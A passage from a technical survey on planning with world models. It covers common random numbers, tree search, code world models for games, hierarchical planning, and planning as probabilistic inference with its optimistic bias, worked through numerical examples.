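If only a handful of plans make sense, the agent can run each one many times in the model and choose the one with the highest average reward. Suppose a robot can push a door once before giving up, or push it twice. As before, 30% of doors are locked and an unlocked door opens on 90% of pushes, so one push succeeds 63% of the time and two pushes succeed 0.7 × 0.99 = 69.3% of the time. With 100 separate rollouts for each plan, the estimated difference has a standard error of

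√((0.63 × 0.37 + 0.693 × 0.307)/100) ≈ 0.067.

This is larger than the true difference of 0.063, and about one comparison in six would favour the worse plan.

Much of this noise arises because one plan happens to meet more locked doors than the other. The agent can remove it by using the same random draws for both plans, so that in each pair of rollouts the door is either locked for both or unlocked for both, and the first push has the same result. The results then differ only if an unlocked door sticks on the first push and opens on the second, which has probability 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.063. The standard error falls to about 0.024, and the worse plan can never come out ahead. With separate draws, the agent would need more than seven times as many rollouts for the same precision. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces this technique, known as common random numbers, to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall.

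Starting both plans from the same random seed often fails to keep their random draws matched. A seed fixes a stream of numbers, and each draw takes the next one. The second push uses an extra number, so the next door's lock and everything after it are drawn from different numbers in the two plans. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) solves this by computing each draw from the event it belongs to, such as "the lock on door 7", so the draws stay matched however the program branches.

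Shared luck can also make a comparison noisier. The variance of the difference between plans A and B is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so sharing helps only if the same luck tends to help both plans. If one plan bets on heads and the other on tails, using the same coin flip doubles the variance.

### Fixed sequences, policies and replanning

A planner that isn't given candidate plans has to generate them. The simplest candidates are fixed sequences of actions, but a fixed sequence can't respond to what happens along the way. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent makes two moves, each up or down. Starting with down earns 20 whatever the second move is. Starting with up leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, moving up again earns 30 and moving down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Both fixed sequences that start with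 up therefore average 15, so the best fixed sequence earns 20. A policy that starts with up and chooses the second move based on the resulting state always earns 30.

Model predictive control is a partial remedy. The planner finds the best sequence it can, executes only the first action, observes the result and plans again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this lets real observations correct the planner's errors but requires a new search for every decision. It doesn't help in the example, because the planner still assigns a first move up a value of 15, so it goes down and never reaches the states where looking would have helped. *Open Loop Execution of Tree-Search Algorithms, extended version* (2018) accepts that replanning with fixed sequences is suboptimal in theory, but argues that it can compete with full policy search in practice and needs fewer samples.

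*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* used this kind of planner in the software-project test described in the first section. Each episode lasts 12 steps, and the score is work shipped minus bugs minus half the technical debt. At each step, the planner tried every three-step sequence of actions in its model and executed the first action of the best one.

| Method | Score | Planning time per episode |
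|---|---|---|
| Search in the synthesised program, 3 steps | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Search in the true environment, 3 steps | 7.5 | under 0.01 seconds |
| Reactive rule, no model | 5.0 | negligible |
| Random actions | 3.8 | none |
| Search with a language model as simulator, 2 steps | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

The paper notes that, in the last result, the system assumed an action had changed nothing whenever the language model's reply did not parse as a state. The score of 0.0 therefore mixes wrong predictions with badly formatted ones, and the paper doesn't separate them. The simulator was also a small model running on a laptop. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a more favourable case, RAP, in which a language model with 33 billion parameters both simulated and planned, and beat GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning on a block-stacking task. The 0.0 is thus weak evidence against language models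 as simulators in general, but the difference in speed is hard to dismiss.

A planner with a fixed amount of computation has to divide it between replanning often and searching widely. Experiments with neural world models suggest that the best division depends on the task. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that replanning raised success in every setting it tested. On a block-pushing task, however, widening a single search raised success from 12.5% to 67.4%, and with equal total search, planning once succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and replanning in 52. Looking further ahead can also help. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead without checking the real outcome succeeded 23% of the time. Replanning after every step raised this to 30%, while looking 30 steps ahead, still without checking, raised it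 to 36%.

### Tree search

Trying every sequence soon becomes impossible. With five actions there are 125 sequences of three steps but almost 10 million of ten steps. Monte Carlo tree search spends its simulations on the more promising ones, by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current state, follow the tree of situations explored so far, choosing an action at each one.
2. On reaching a situation that isn't in the tree, add it.
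3. Estimate its value, for example by playing on at random to the end.
4. Use the result to update the average reward of every action along the path.

The usual rule for the first step, which *SYMPHONY* (2026) sets out, picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + c √(ln N / n),

where N counts the visits to the current situation, n counts the visits to the option, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose one action has averaged 0.6 over 80 visits and another has averaged 0.5 over 20. With c = 1, their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the second action next, because it knows less about it.

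If the tree has a separate branch for each random outcome, the search can choose a different next action after each one, so it finds the policy worth 30 in the earlier example. Merging the outcomes makes the tree smaller, but the search then again compares fixed sequences of actions. *Adaptive Thompson Sampling Stacks for Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning* (2019) notes that such searches generally settle on suboptimal plans in random environments.

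When a program stores its random seed in the state, a planner should start each simulation with a fresh seed. *World-Time Compute* stores the seed this way in its random environments so that anyone can replay a rollout exactly. But if a planner copies the real seed into its simulations, they will reveal which pushes are going to succeed, and the planner will choose actions based on random outcomes that it shouldn't be able to predict.

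### When to open the door

In the Tiger problem, the outcome of a plan depends on a hidden state. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

This gives the values found earlier (−45 at p = 0.5, −6.5 at 0.85 and about +6.7 at 0.97). The value is positive only when p exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91, so a single sound is never enough to justify opening a door.

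Suppose first that the game ends when a door opens, and that the agent listens until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. Two sounds agree 74.5% of the time, and if they disagree, the belief returns to 0.5. The agent listens 2/0.745 ≈ 2.7 times on average, so the policy is worth 6.7 − 2.7 = +4.0. Similar calculations, without discounting, give the values for other leads.

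| Lead required | Belief when opening | Value of opening | Average listens | Value of one round | Reward per action over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.63 |

In a single round, it is best to wait for a lead of three before opening a door. At a lead of two, opening immediately is worth 6.7, while listening once more and then continuing is worth about 7.8. If a new round starts whenever a door opens, as in the program given earlier, each extra sound also delays the next treasure, so it is better to open at a lead of two.

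Listening is useful only because the agent can choose its next action based on what it hears. A fixed sequence such as "listen, then open the right-hand door" is worth −46, one less than opening a door immediately. If the agent could also walk away for a reward of zero, a planner that considered only fixed sequences would leave at once and miss a policy worth +5.2.

### Searching over beliefs

A planner can find such policies automatically by building its tree from histories of actions and observations. POMCP, one such algorithm, starts each simulation from a state sampled from the current belief. Simulations with the tiger on either side pass through the same "heard left" branch, so the value of opening a door there averages over both possibilities. If the planner solved each sampled state separately, it would find the treasure every time and assign no value to listening.

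That mistake is one result of determinising a model, which means replacing its random outcomes or hidden values with fixed ones so that a faster search method can handle it. The planner also ignores what happens when things go wrong. Suppose a robot can take a detour of ten steps or a shortcut of four steps through a door that opens 63% of the time. If the door stays shut, the robot must turn back and the whole trip takes 24 steps. The shortcut averages 0.63 × 4 + 0.37 × 24 = 11.4 steps, so the detour is better. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome counts only four steps for the shortcut and takes it, and replanning at the shut door doesn't recover the steps already wasted.

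The planner in POMDP Coder, from Curtis and colleagues, determinises more carefully. It searches over beliefs, not states, so it can still see that listening is informative. For each action, it samples an observation and treats the resulting belief as the outcome. It then adds the following to the cost of the path:

−(expected reward) − λ log P(observation) + α × (entropy of the new belief) + (cost of the action).

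The second term penalizes plans that rely on an improbable observation. The third favours actions that reduce uncertainty about where things are, measured by the entropy of the belief. In Tiger, the path "hear left, hear left, open right" has an expected reward of 6.7 − 2 = 4.7. The policy of listening until one side leads by two is worth only 4.0, because its value includes the cases the path omits, where the second sound disagrees with the first. The penalty discourages plans that depend on such overestimates, but it doesn't calculate how large the overestimate is.

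In return, the planner can recognise when two paths lead to the same belief and search from that belief only once. Curtis and colleagues found this necessary for many of their larger grid worlds. They say the method is not optimal but was good enough for every problem they tested.

### Code world models for board and card games

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) combined a learned program with tree search in ten games. Four of the games were new, so the language model could not have seen them in training, and five involved hidden information. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules in English and recordings of five plays. It wrote the game as a Python program, then repaired the program until it passed tests made from the recordings or the model ran out of attempts.

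For the games with hidden information, Gemini also wrote a function that samples possible histories, like the one in Serapio and colleagues' card-game simulators. The tree search starts each simulation from one of these histories. It pools the results of all situations that look the same to the player, so its choices can't depend on cards the player hasn't seen.

The tests check that a sampled history reproduces the player's observations. Passing them shows that the history is possible, but not that the function samples it with the right frequency. In poker, for example, an opponent's large bet should usually make a strong hand more probable, but a function that treats every remaining card as equally likely would still pass.

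Gemini also wrote value functions, which estimate how good a position is without playing it out. The researchers chose among them by holding tournaments inside the learned program. The value functions improved play in only two games, generalised tic-tac-toe and bargaining.

The search ran 1,000 simulations per move. It played against a random player, Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and the same search using the game's true code. For games that end in a win, loss or draw, the table gives wins out of 100 for the learned program's player when it moved first and when it moved second.

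| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of these, forfeits by Gemini | Wins against search with true code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Connect Four | 100 / 100 | 2 / 1 | 69 / 28 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 89 / 93 | 0 / 0 | 88 / 37 |
| Backgammon | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 8 / 7 |
| Generalised chess | 100 / 100 | 92 / 97 | 18 / 49 |
| Quadranto | 91 / 75 | 16 / 0 | 6 / 11 |
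| Hand of War | 35 / 33 | 16 / 0 | 20 / 31 |

All the other tic-tac-toe games were draws, as were most of the Quadranto games against the true code. In bargaining, the player using the learned program earned about 8.9 points per game when it moved first, compared with Gemini's 3.3. The Leduc poker results were too variable to show which player was better. Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their method beat or matched Gemini in nine games, but not in Hand of War.

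The forfeits weaken this conclusion. A player forfeited by making an illegal move or failing to answer in time, and the arena did not tell players which moves were legal. Gemini forfeited every game of backgammon and almost every game of generalised chess and gin rummy, so these results show that it could not follow the rules unaided but do not show that it lacked strategy. The results for Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence that search helps. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) also found that search helps in Connect Four, where search in a learned program beat the language model that wrote the program by 29 games to 1.

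The backgammon result against the true code is also odd. The learned programs predicted 99.9% of test transitions correctly and used the same search, yet they lost 92% of games when moving first and 93% when moving second. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two players as similarly good, but equal players would split the wins in a dice game far more evenly. The learned programs, or the way the search used them, must have had a fault that the transition tests did not reveal.

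### Training a policy inside the model

Search takes time at every move, whereas a trained policy can act almost immediately. The policy can learn by practising in the world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the training algorithm doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the model can be a program full of branches and loops. However, the policy may learn to exploit the model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against long simulated rollouts while a model is still immature.

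Lehrach and colleagues used PPO, the reinforcement-learning baseline from earlier sections, to train policies inside learned programs. Each policy trained for 10 million steps against an opponent that moved at random, and they kept the best of five runs. Tree search in the same kind of program beat the policy in every game of Connect Four and at least 97% of backgammon games. Against Gemini at Connect Four, the policy won 92% of games when moving first and 2% when moving second. Training against a random opponent probably explains much of this weakness, since such an opponent rarely exploits a mistake. Results between the policy and tree search were closer in the games with hidden information. The policy came out ahead in bargaining and Hand of War, though more than half of its Hand of War wins were forfeits.

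### Planning at two levels

Long plans are hard to find even when nothing is random. With four possible moves, there are about 10¹⁸ sequences of 30 moves. If the planner can divide the task into three stages of ten moves each, it has to consider only about 3 million sequences. Real searches skip repeated states, so they consider fewer sequences in both cases, but dividing the task still helps.

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) use this idea in TheoryCoder, a system described in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*. People write a few abstract actions in PDDL, such as "move to x" or "push a box into a hole", with their preconditions and effects. A standard planner finds a sequence of these actions that reaches the goal. For each action, a second search then looks for ordinary moves that achieve its effect, using a Python transition program that GPT-4o wrote from experience.

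On the first level of a version of Sokoban, TheoryCoder found a plan in 25 seconds, while the same system without abstract actions found none in 500 seconds. On the second level, the times were 0.4 and 150 seconds. TheoryCoder made only one call to a language model for all five Sokoban levels, because it could reuse its program on later levels. GPT-o1, planning directly, made 25 calls and failed four of the levels.

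The division into stages works only if finishing one stage doesn't ruin the next. In Sokoban, the quickest way to push one box into a hole may trap another in a corner. To prevent this, the researchers added "no box is stuck" to the effects of the abstract action. Designing such abstractions takes insight into the game, so the researchers had done part of the planning before TheoryCoder started. Because all the games were deterministic, the system could join the stages into one fixed sequence.

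In TheoryCoder-2, the system presented in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie et al., 2026), the language model writes the abstract actions too. The system starts with a toy example of an abstract action and adds to its library as it moves from easier to harder games. It learned to move to a target in a labyrinth and reused this skill in a maze and in Sokoban. It then learned to pick up keys and unlock doors, and combined these skills in larger levels with several rooms. It used about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens on each of the three combined levels, compared with about 120,000 for WorldCoder. Only TheoryCoder-2 solved both the first and the third level, and no system solved the second.

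Over all 13 tasks, TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens, compared with 438,000 for WorldCoder and 157,000 for the reasoning model o4-mini, which planned directly. When TheoryCoder-2 started afresh on each task, it used 268,000, more than o4-mini, so its saving over direct planning came from reusing what it had learned on earlier tasks. Its performance also depended on how people represented the state. When the state used separate names for open and closed doors, the language model wrote faulty tests for whether a door was open. Giving each door a true-or-false "closed" attribute fixed the problem.

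### When the search is the limit

A better world model doesn't help if the planner can't find the good plans in it. On Six and colleagues' larger MineSweeper boards, the planner almost always lost even with the true programs. *IMWM* (2026) similarly found that, in tasks where neural world models normally make the predictions, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics barely improved the results and made them slightly worse on one task. *IMWM* claims this only for its own search budget and cost function, since a larger search might have made use of the better predictions.

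Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, show how to tell search failures from scoring failures when a working plan is already known. On a block-pushing task, the model gave the known solution a cost of 0.091, while the best of the 900 candidates recorded from the search had a cost of 0.33. The model would have ranked the known solution first if the search had proposed it, and adding plans from past demonstrations to the candidates led to a success. On a door-opening task, the model gave the search's plan a lower cost than the known solution and predicted that the door would open, but it opened only halfway. More search with that model could have found more plans with misleadingly low costs.

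Planners can be compared even without a known solution. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with a given model, cost function and search budget, and search error as the rest of a planner's failure rate. Suppose one planner fails in 40% of episodes and another with the same model and budget fails in 25%. Then search error accounts for at least 15 percentage points of the first planner's failure rate, and model error is at most 25%. The comparison alone can't show whether the second planner found good plans that the first one missed or avoided situations in which the model's predictions were wrong.

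## Planning by conditioning the program on success

Planning as inference starts from the desired result, whereas forward search proposes actions and simulates what follows. The agent writes a program in which its own actions are random draws, conditions the program on success, and finds which actions the successful runs contain. It therefore uses the same inference engine to choose actions and to update its beliefs after an observation.

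Success is usually a matter of degree. A run τ, meaning all the states and actions in one simulated episode, receives the probability

p(τ | success) ∝ p(τ) exp(R(τ)),

where p(τ) is the run's probability when the actions come from a prior, often a uniform one, and R(τ) is its total reward. Rewards add up over an episode while probabilities multiply, and the exponential converts one into the other, because exp(r₁ + r₂) = exp(r₁) × exp(r₂). Each step's reward therefore acts like one more observation with its own likelihood. Suppose three actions lead with certainty to rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so their probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the third action would have a probability above 99.99%.

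Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues point out in *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) that researchers have used the name "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Attias (2003) looked for the single most probable combination of states and actions. Toussaint and Storkey (2006) put the policy into the model and adjusted its parameters to make reward more likely. Wingate and colleagues (2011) used MCMC to search over policies in probabilistic programs, but only for problems in which actions have deterministic effects. Levine's 2018 review covers both the most probable run and the full distribution over runs, both of which give exact plans only when the environment is deterministic.

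### A policy written as a program

In the Canadian traveller problem, an agent crosses a road network after bad weather has closed some of the roads, and it learns which ones are closed only when it reaches a junction. *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2016) models both the roads and the traveller in one Anglican program. The traveller tries a road, backs up at dead ends and tries another. The only choice the program doesn't fix is which road to try first. It draws a preference for each road from a gamma distribution, and the traveller takes the open road with the highest preference. A tag marks these draws as policy parameters, so the engine may change their distributions but not the distribution of the weather.

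Let φ stand for the settings of those distributions and θ for the preferences drawn in one run. The expected reward J then has the gradient

∇J(φ) = E[R(τ) ∇ log p_φ(θ)].

The engine estimates the gradient of expected reward from 1,000 runs, changes φ slightly and repeats. In practice, it first subtracts a baseline from the reward, so φ moves toward preferences that did better than usual and away from those that did worse. The formula contains no derivative of the simulator, so the program can branch and loop freely. If only some runs use a parameter, the engine averages over those runs. This method is REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement-learning algorithm, when applied to ordinary policies.

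On networks of 20 and 50 junctions, the learned policy's journeys became, on average, about as short as those of a heuristic that assumes every unseen road is open. Van de Meent and colleagues call this heuristic close to optimal, so the policy had little room to do better. Learning converged consistently after about 100 updates, or 100,000 simulated journeys. In RockSample, where a rover looks for valuable rocks with a sensor that works poorly at a distance, the policy learned sensible routes, such as always stopping at a rock on the way to another.

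The third test was a version of the game Guess Who, in which the agent has to identify one of 24 people from answers that are right 90% of the time. The learned policy did better than asking random questions and better than a rule that picks the question with the greatest immediate benefit. In all three problems, the uncertainty lies in hidden facts and noisy observations. The actions have deterministic effects, so these tests do not include actions with random effects, which cause the most trouble for planning as inference.

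### The gamble that conditioning prefers

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is 1.

```
def choose():
    action = sample(Uniform(["sure", "gamble"]))
    if action == "sure":
        reward = 5
    else:
        reward = 10 if sample(Bernoulli(0.1)) else 0
    factor(reward)        # multiply this run's weight by exp(reward)
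    return action
```

The sure reward has weight e⁵ ≈ 148, and the gamble has weight 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰ ≈ 2,204. After conditioning, the program returns "gamble" with probability 2,204/2,352, or 94%. An agent that followed the program would earn about 1.25 on average, instead of the 5 it would get by always taking the sure reward.

Reweighting raises the chance of winning, given that the agent gambles, from 10% to 99.96%, because winning runs receive far more weight than losing ones. Conditioning on a good result changes the distribution of everything that could have contributed to it, including luck, and so treats luck as if the agent controlled it. Researchers call this optimistic inference.

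Making the rewards smaller doesn't solve the problem. If we multiply them all by a factor λ, the probability of choosing the sure reward peaks at 62.5%, when λ is about 0.22. As λ shrinks further, all the weights approach 1 and the choice approaches a coin flip.

The gradient method of van de Meent and colleagues, described above, would learn to take the sure 5 rather than gamble, because its update follows the expected reward. If p is the probability of gambling, the expected reward is 5 − 4p, which falls as p rises, while the expected weight is 148 + 2,055p, which rises. They state that maximising one is equivalent to maximising the other, but this example shows that it isn't.

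### Planning as its own type of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compare the calculations by writing each one as variational inference. The planner looks for a distribution q over states and actions that maximizes the average log-weight plus an entropy term, which measures how spread out q is. The calculations differ only in which kind of spread this term measures.

| Type of inference | Spread that earns a bonus | What it finds |
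|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Next states and actions | How common each action is in good runs |
| Planning | Next states, given the state and action | The best policy |
| Marginal MAP | States, given the whole action sequence | The best fixed sequence of actions |
| MAP | None | The single best run |

A planner shouldn't earn a bonus for spreading its actions, because it can simply pick the best one. It does need the bonus for next states. Combined with the model's own probabilities, this bonus becomes a penalty for imagining outcomes that differ from the model's predictions. With rewards scaled by λ, planning inference chooses the policy with the highest value of

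E_q[R] − (1/λ) × KL(imagined outcomes ‖ model's outcomes),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and q is free to imagine whatever outcomes give the highest total.

For the gamble with λ = 1, the penalty for treating a win as certain is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. This leaves 10 − 2.3 = 7.7, which is more than the sure reward of 5, so planning inference takes the gamble every time. The correct entropy term therefore doesn't prevent wishful thinking by itself. A smaller λ increases the penalty, and below about 0.44 the method chooses the sure reward. As λ approaches zero, the method maximises the expected reward exactly.

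The entropy term does matter for plans that must react to events. In the previous section's two-move example, the best fixed sequence earned 20, but a policy that used an observation to choose its second move earned 30. Marginal MAP can find only the fixed sequence, even with a small λ, while planning inference finds the policy. In a deterministic environment there is nothing to react to, so MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference give the same result.

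Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues developed value belief propagation for states made of many variables. It passes messages only between variables that directly affect one another, so it doesn't have to list every joint state. Forward messages carry the probability of each value under the current plan, and backward messages carry the future reward that each value can lead to. On an ordinary MDP, one backward and one forward pass give the exact solution. When many variables interact, the result is approximate and the messages may not converge.

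On 5,000 small random problems, value belief propagation chose better actions than the other inference methods when the environment was very random, even though some of those methods were exact. Exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when the problems were nearly deterministic. In another test, the agent could accept a lower reward to make the environment easier to handle without reacting to what happened. Value belief propagation kept reacting and earned a reward of 1. SOGBOFA-LC\*, a planner that uses fixed action sequences, gave up some of its ability to react and earned 0.33.

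The largest test used 60 problems in six domains from a 2011 planning competition. Value belief propagation was competitive with the best alternatives in the four domains that were almost deterministic. In the other two, the Game of Life and a computer-network task called SysAdmin, it clearly beat SOGBOFA-LC, the most sophisticated of the earlier methods. None of the six domains was as random as the synthetic problems on which value belief propagation had its largest advantage.

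### Averaging over luck first

Another remedy is to compute the expected reward of each option before taking the exponential. The sure reward still has weight e⁵, but the gamble now has weight e¹ ≈ 2.7, so the agent takes the sure reward 98% of the time.

In a probabilistic program, this leads to nested conditioning. An outer program draws a policy, an inner program works out the policy's expected reward, and the outer program conditions on the result. If the inner program estimates the expected reward by simulation, it needs enough runs. With n inner runs, the gamble's average weight is

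(0.1 × e^(10/n) + 0.9)ⁿ.

This is 248 for two runs, so the agent would still prefer the gamble. It falls to 4.9 for ten runs and 2.8 for 100 runs.

*Bayesian Policy Search for Stochastic Domains* (Tolpin, Zhou and Yang, 2020) avoids the inner simulations by making the probability of success a linear function of the reward instead of an exponential one. If rewards lie between L and U, a run with reward r succeeds with probability (r − L)/(U − L). Averaging this probability over an action's outcomes gives the same result as applying the formula to the action's average reward, so no nesting is necessary. With bounds of 0 and 10, a sure reward of 5 succeeds half the time and the gamble succeeds 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 runs of each, 500 and 100 remain, so the agent takes the sure reward with probability 83%. This probability depends on the bounds, and drops to 58% if the lower bound is −10.

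Their sampler draws one set of random events at a time, compares the current policy with a new one under the same events, and switches with a probability that depends on the ratio of their rewards. As written, it does not quite sample from the linear rule. For the gamble, it chooses the sure reward about 90% of the time instead of 83%, because it favours whichever policy does better more often. This can rank the worse option higher. Given a sure reward of 1 and a 40% chance of 10, with a lower bound of 0, it would choose the sure reward 62% of the time, although the gamble has an expected reward of 4. On the Canadian traveller problem and RockSample, the sampler found policies about as good as those from the 2016 gradient method, so the flaw may matter little when rewards are less lopsided.

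A more general solution is to condition a program on a whole distribution instead of a single observed value. Tolpin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning*, define the weight as

exp(E[log p(y | x)]),

where y follows the given distribution. If x is a policy and y is the luck, the program has to accept the luck's distribution as it stands, and the gamble again gets weight e¹. In one test, a boat crossed a lake while the wind changed at random. Its policy had a single unknown number, the assumed cost of each remaining unit of distance. Inference put this number at about 3.5 to 3.9 for three sizes of lake. The resulting policy was cheaper than always heading as directly as possible for the goal, and it came close to the optimal policy, which needs a separate entry for every combination of position, sail and wind.

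### A distribution over whole policies

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, applies the same weight, exp(expected return), to complete deterministic policies. The remaining randomness then represents doubt about which policy is best. Tolpin treats the size of a reward as the strength of a preference, so an advantage of 4 means the agent chooses the sure reward 98% of the time. Recording the same rewards in units ten times larger, as 0.5 and 1 instead of 5 and 10, would lower that to 60%. To get the most reward, an agent should take the most probable policy instead of sampling one.

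In a single decision, policy inference gives the same probabilities as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. The two methods differ when the agent can return to a state. Suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and another gives no reward and returns the agent to the same state half the time. Policy inference picks the rewarding action with probability 73%. The entropy-regularised agent picks it with probability 55%, because each return gives it another chance to earn the bonus.

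Luck can still distort the approximate calculation. Tolpin uses sequential Monte Carlo, which duplicates simulated agents that are doing well, including some that are merely lucky. The algorithm therefore makes every simulated agent in a batch face the same random events. In a slippery grid with a swamp that carries a penalty, agents that faced the same events mostly moved away from the swamp. When Tolpin gave each agent its own random events, the agents often took the shortest and riskiest path to the goal.

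In Blackjack, the best policy loses 0.06 per game, while policy inference lost 0.19. Multiplying the rewards by 100 reduced the loss to 0.12. Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used entropy-regularised method, lost 0.32 with its default entropy bonus and 0.08 with a bonus one hundredth as large.

Larger rewards instead lowered the success rate in Triangle Tireworld, a driving problem in which a flat tyre without a spare ends the trip. On one instance, policy inference reached the goal 47% of the time with the original rewards and 57% after Tolpin divided them by five. An exact posterior would concentrate on better policies as rewards grew, so the approximation probably caused the drop. It used only ten simulated agents, which makes the peak of a sharply peaked distribution hard to find.

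### Adding a reward for information

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, scores a plan by its expected free energy. The score is the sum of three terms, and lower is better:

- Risk is the divergence between the states the agent expects and the states it prefers.
- Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be in those states.
- Novelty, which counts as negative, is how much the observations would teach the agent about unknown parameters.

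*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) proves that ordinary variational inference can minimise this score plus a penalty for changing beliefs, if the model includes certain extra priors. These priors are unusual because they depend on the result of the inference. One, for example, weights each plan by the exponential of the entropy of the states that inference predicts for it. Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors to make the terms match, so the theorem shows that the two formulations are compatible but gives no independent reason for a planner to seek information. The optimiser has to find beliefs that agree with priors computed from those same beliefs, and Nuijten and colleagues report that it did so reliably in their tests.

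The table gives success rates, with the same optimiser for the first three rows.

| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Planning inference | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| With the extra priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Standard expected free energy, fixed plans | 100% | 61% | not run |
| Sophisticated Inference, a tree search | 100% | 94% | not run |

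In the T-maze, the reward is in one of two arms, and a cue in another location shows which. Only the methods that value information went to the cue. The Reactivity Maze adds random movement and a safe exit with a smaller reward, and marginal inference always took the safe exit. In DoorKey, a MiniGrid task, the agent finds the key and door just by moving around, and the extra priors gave no advantage.

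A planner that searches over beliefs would visit the cue without a separate reward for information, for the same reason that it listens in the Tiger problem. With rewards of +1 for the right arm and −1 for the wrong one, visiting the cue raises the expected total from 0 to 1. The version of planning inference in the table couldn't account for this benefit because it let each planned action depend on the agent's location but not on what the cue had shown. The first two results therefore don't show that an agent needs a separate reward for information. Such a reward can also distract the agent. If an irrelevant parameter has two equally likely values, learning which is correct gives ln 2 ≈ 0.69 of novelty, as much as doubling the agent's preference for a state.

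For the gamble, suppose the agent's preferences are proportional to exp(reward). The agent takes the sure reward 97.5% of the time if its beliefs about the outcome stay at the true odds, but gambles about 94% of the time if the optimiser can adjust those beliefs along with the plan. The equations for the Reactivity Maze and DoorKey allow this adjustment. Nuijten and colleagues also describe planning inference as essentially maximising expected reward, but their version corresponds to λ = 1, at which the agent takes the gamble.

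### When the other agent is a program too

Bob and Alice want to meet at one of two bars, but Bob has left his phone at home. Each normally goes to the first bar 55% of the time. A natural program for Alice draws a bar for each of them and conditions on the two being the same. She then goes to the first bar with probability

0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) ≈ 60%.

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) point out in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* that this is irrational. If Alice cares only about meeting Bob and he favours the first bar, she should always go there, which gives her a 55% chance of meeting him. Going there only 60% of the time lowers the chance to 51%. Conditioning on the meeting treats Bob's choice as if it would follow hers, just as conditioning on success treated the gamble's outcome as if the agent controlled it.

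Alice may also expect Bob to think about her. Her program then contains a program for Bob, which contains another program for Alice, down to some fixed depth. With naive conditioning, each level multiplies the odds of the first bar by 0.55/0.45, so Alice goes there 65% of the time at depth two and 90% at depth ten. Adding levels improves the plan, but each one still contains the original mistake.

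Tolpin and Dobkin's alternative describes preferences as probabilities. Suppose that if Alice knew where Bob was going and had no favourite bar, she would choose his bar 90% of the time. Stochastic conditioning on Bob's expected behaviour then gives

log-odds of the first bar = ln(0.55/0.45) + (2b − 1) × ln(0.9/0.1),

where b is the probability that Bob goes there. When both reason this way, their choices settle at about 85% for the first bar. Alice remains random by design, because Tolpin and Dobkin argue that someone who varies between two bars may like variety and isn't necessarily making mistakes. This is a claim about people. A robot with a stated reward has no such reason to vary its choices.

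Predictions don't always converge as the reasoning gets deeper. If Bob wants to meet Alice and she wants equally strongly to avoid him, their predicted choices swing between the bars as the depth increases. The swings grow because a small change in one person's log-odds changes the other's by about 1.1 times as much. With weaker preferences, where 90% becomes 75%, the factor is about 0.55 and the swings die out.

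The same program can also infer what another agent wants from what that agent does. Alice can condition on three of Bob's visits and treat how much he wants to meet her as unknown. In 96 of 100 paired samples, the inferred wish was stronger after three visits to the first bar than after three to the second. Forward search has no direct equivalent to this inference because it finds actions for a known goal.

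### When conditioning beats search

Conditioning is a good way to plan when actions have nearly certain effects, because lucky outcomes, which can make a bad action look good, are then rare. It also helps when the state has many variables but each depends on only a few others. A binary variable with three binary parents and five possible actions needs a table of 80 numbers, which message passing can handle easily, but with 30 binary parents the table would need about 10 billion.

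Inference-based planners have competed well with search on problems of this kind. In *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces*, Wu and Khardon (2022) say that SOGBOFA outperformed other planners, including search-based ones, on problems from the 2018 planning competition, while Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues list it as the runner-up. The evidence that value belief propagation competes with search is weaker, because its tests on the 2011 problems compared it only with other inference methods.

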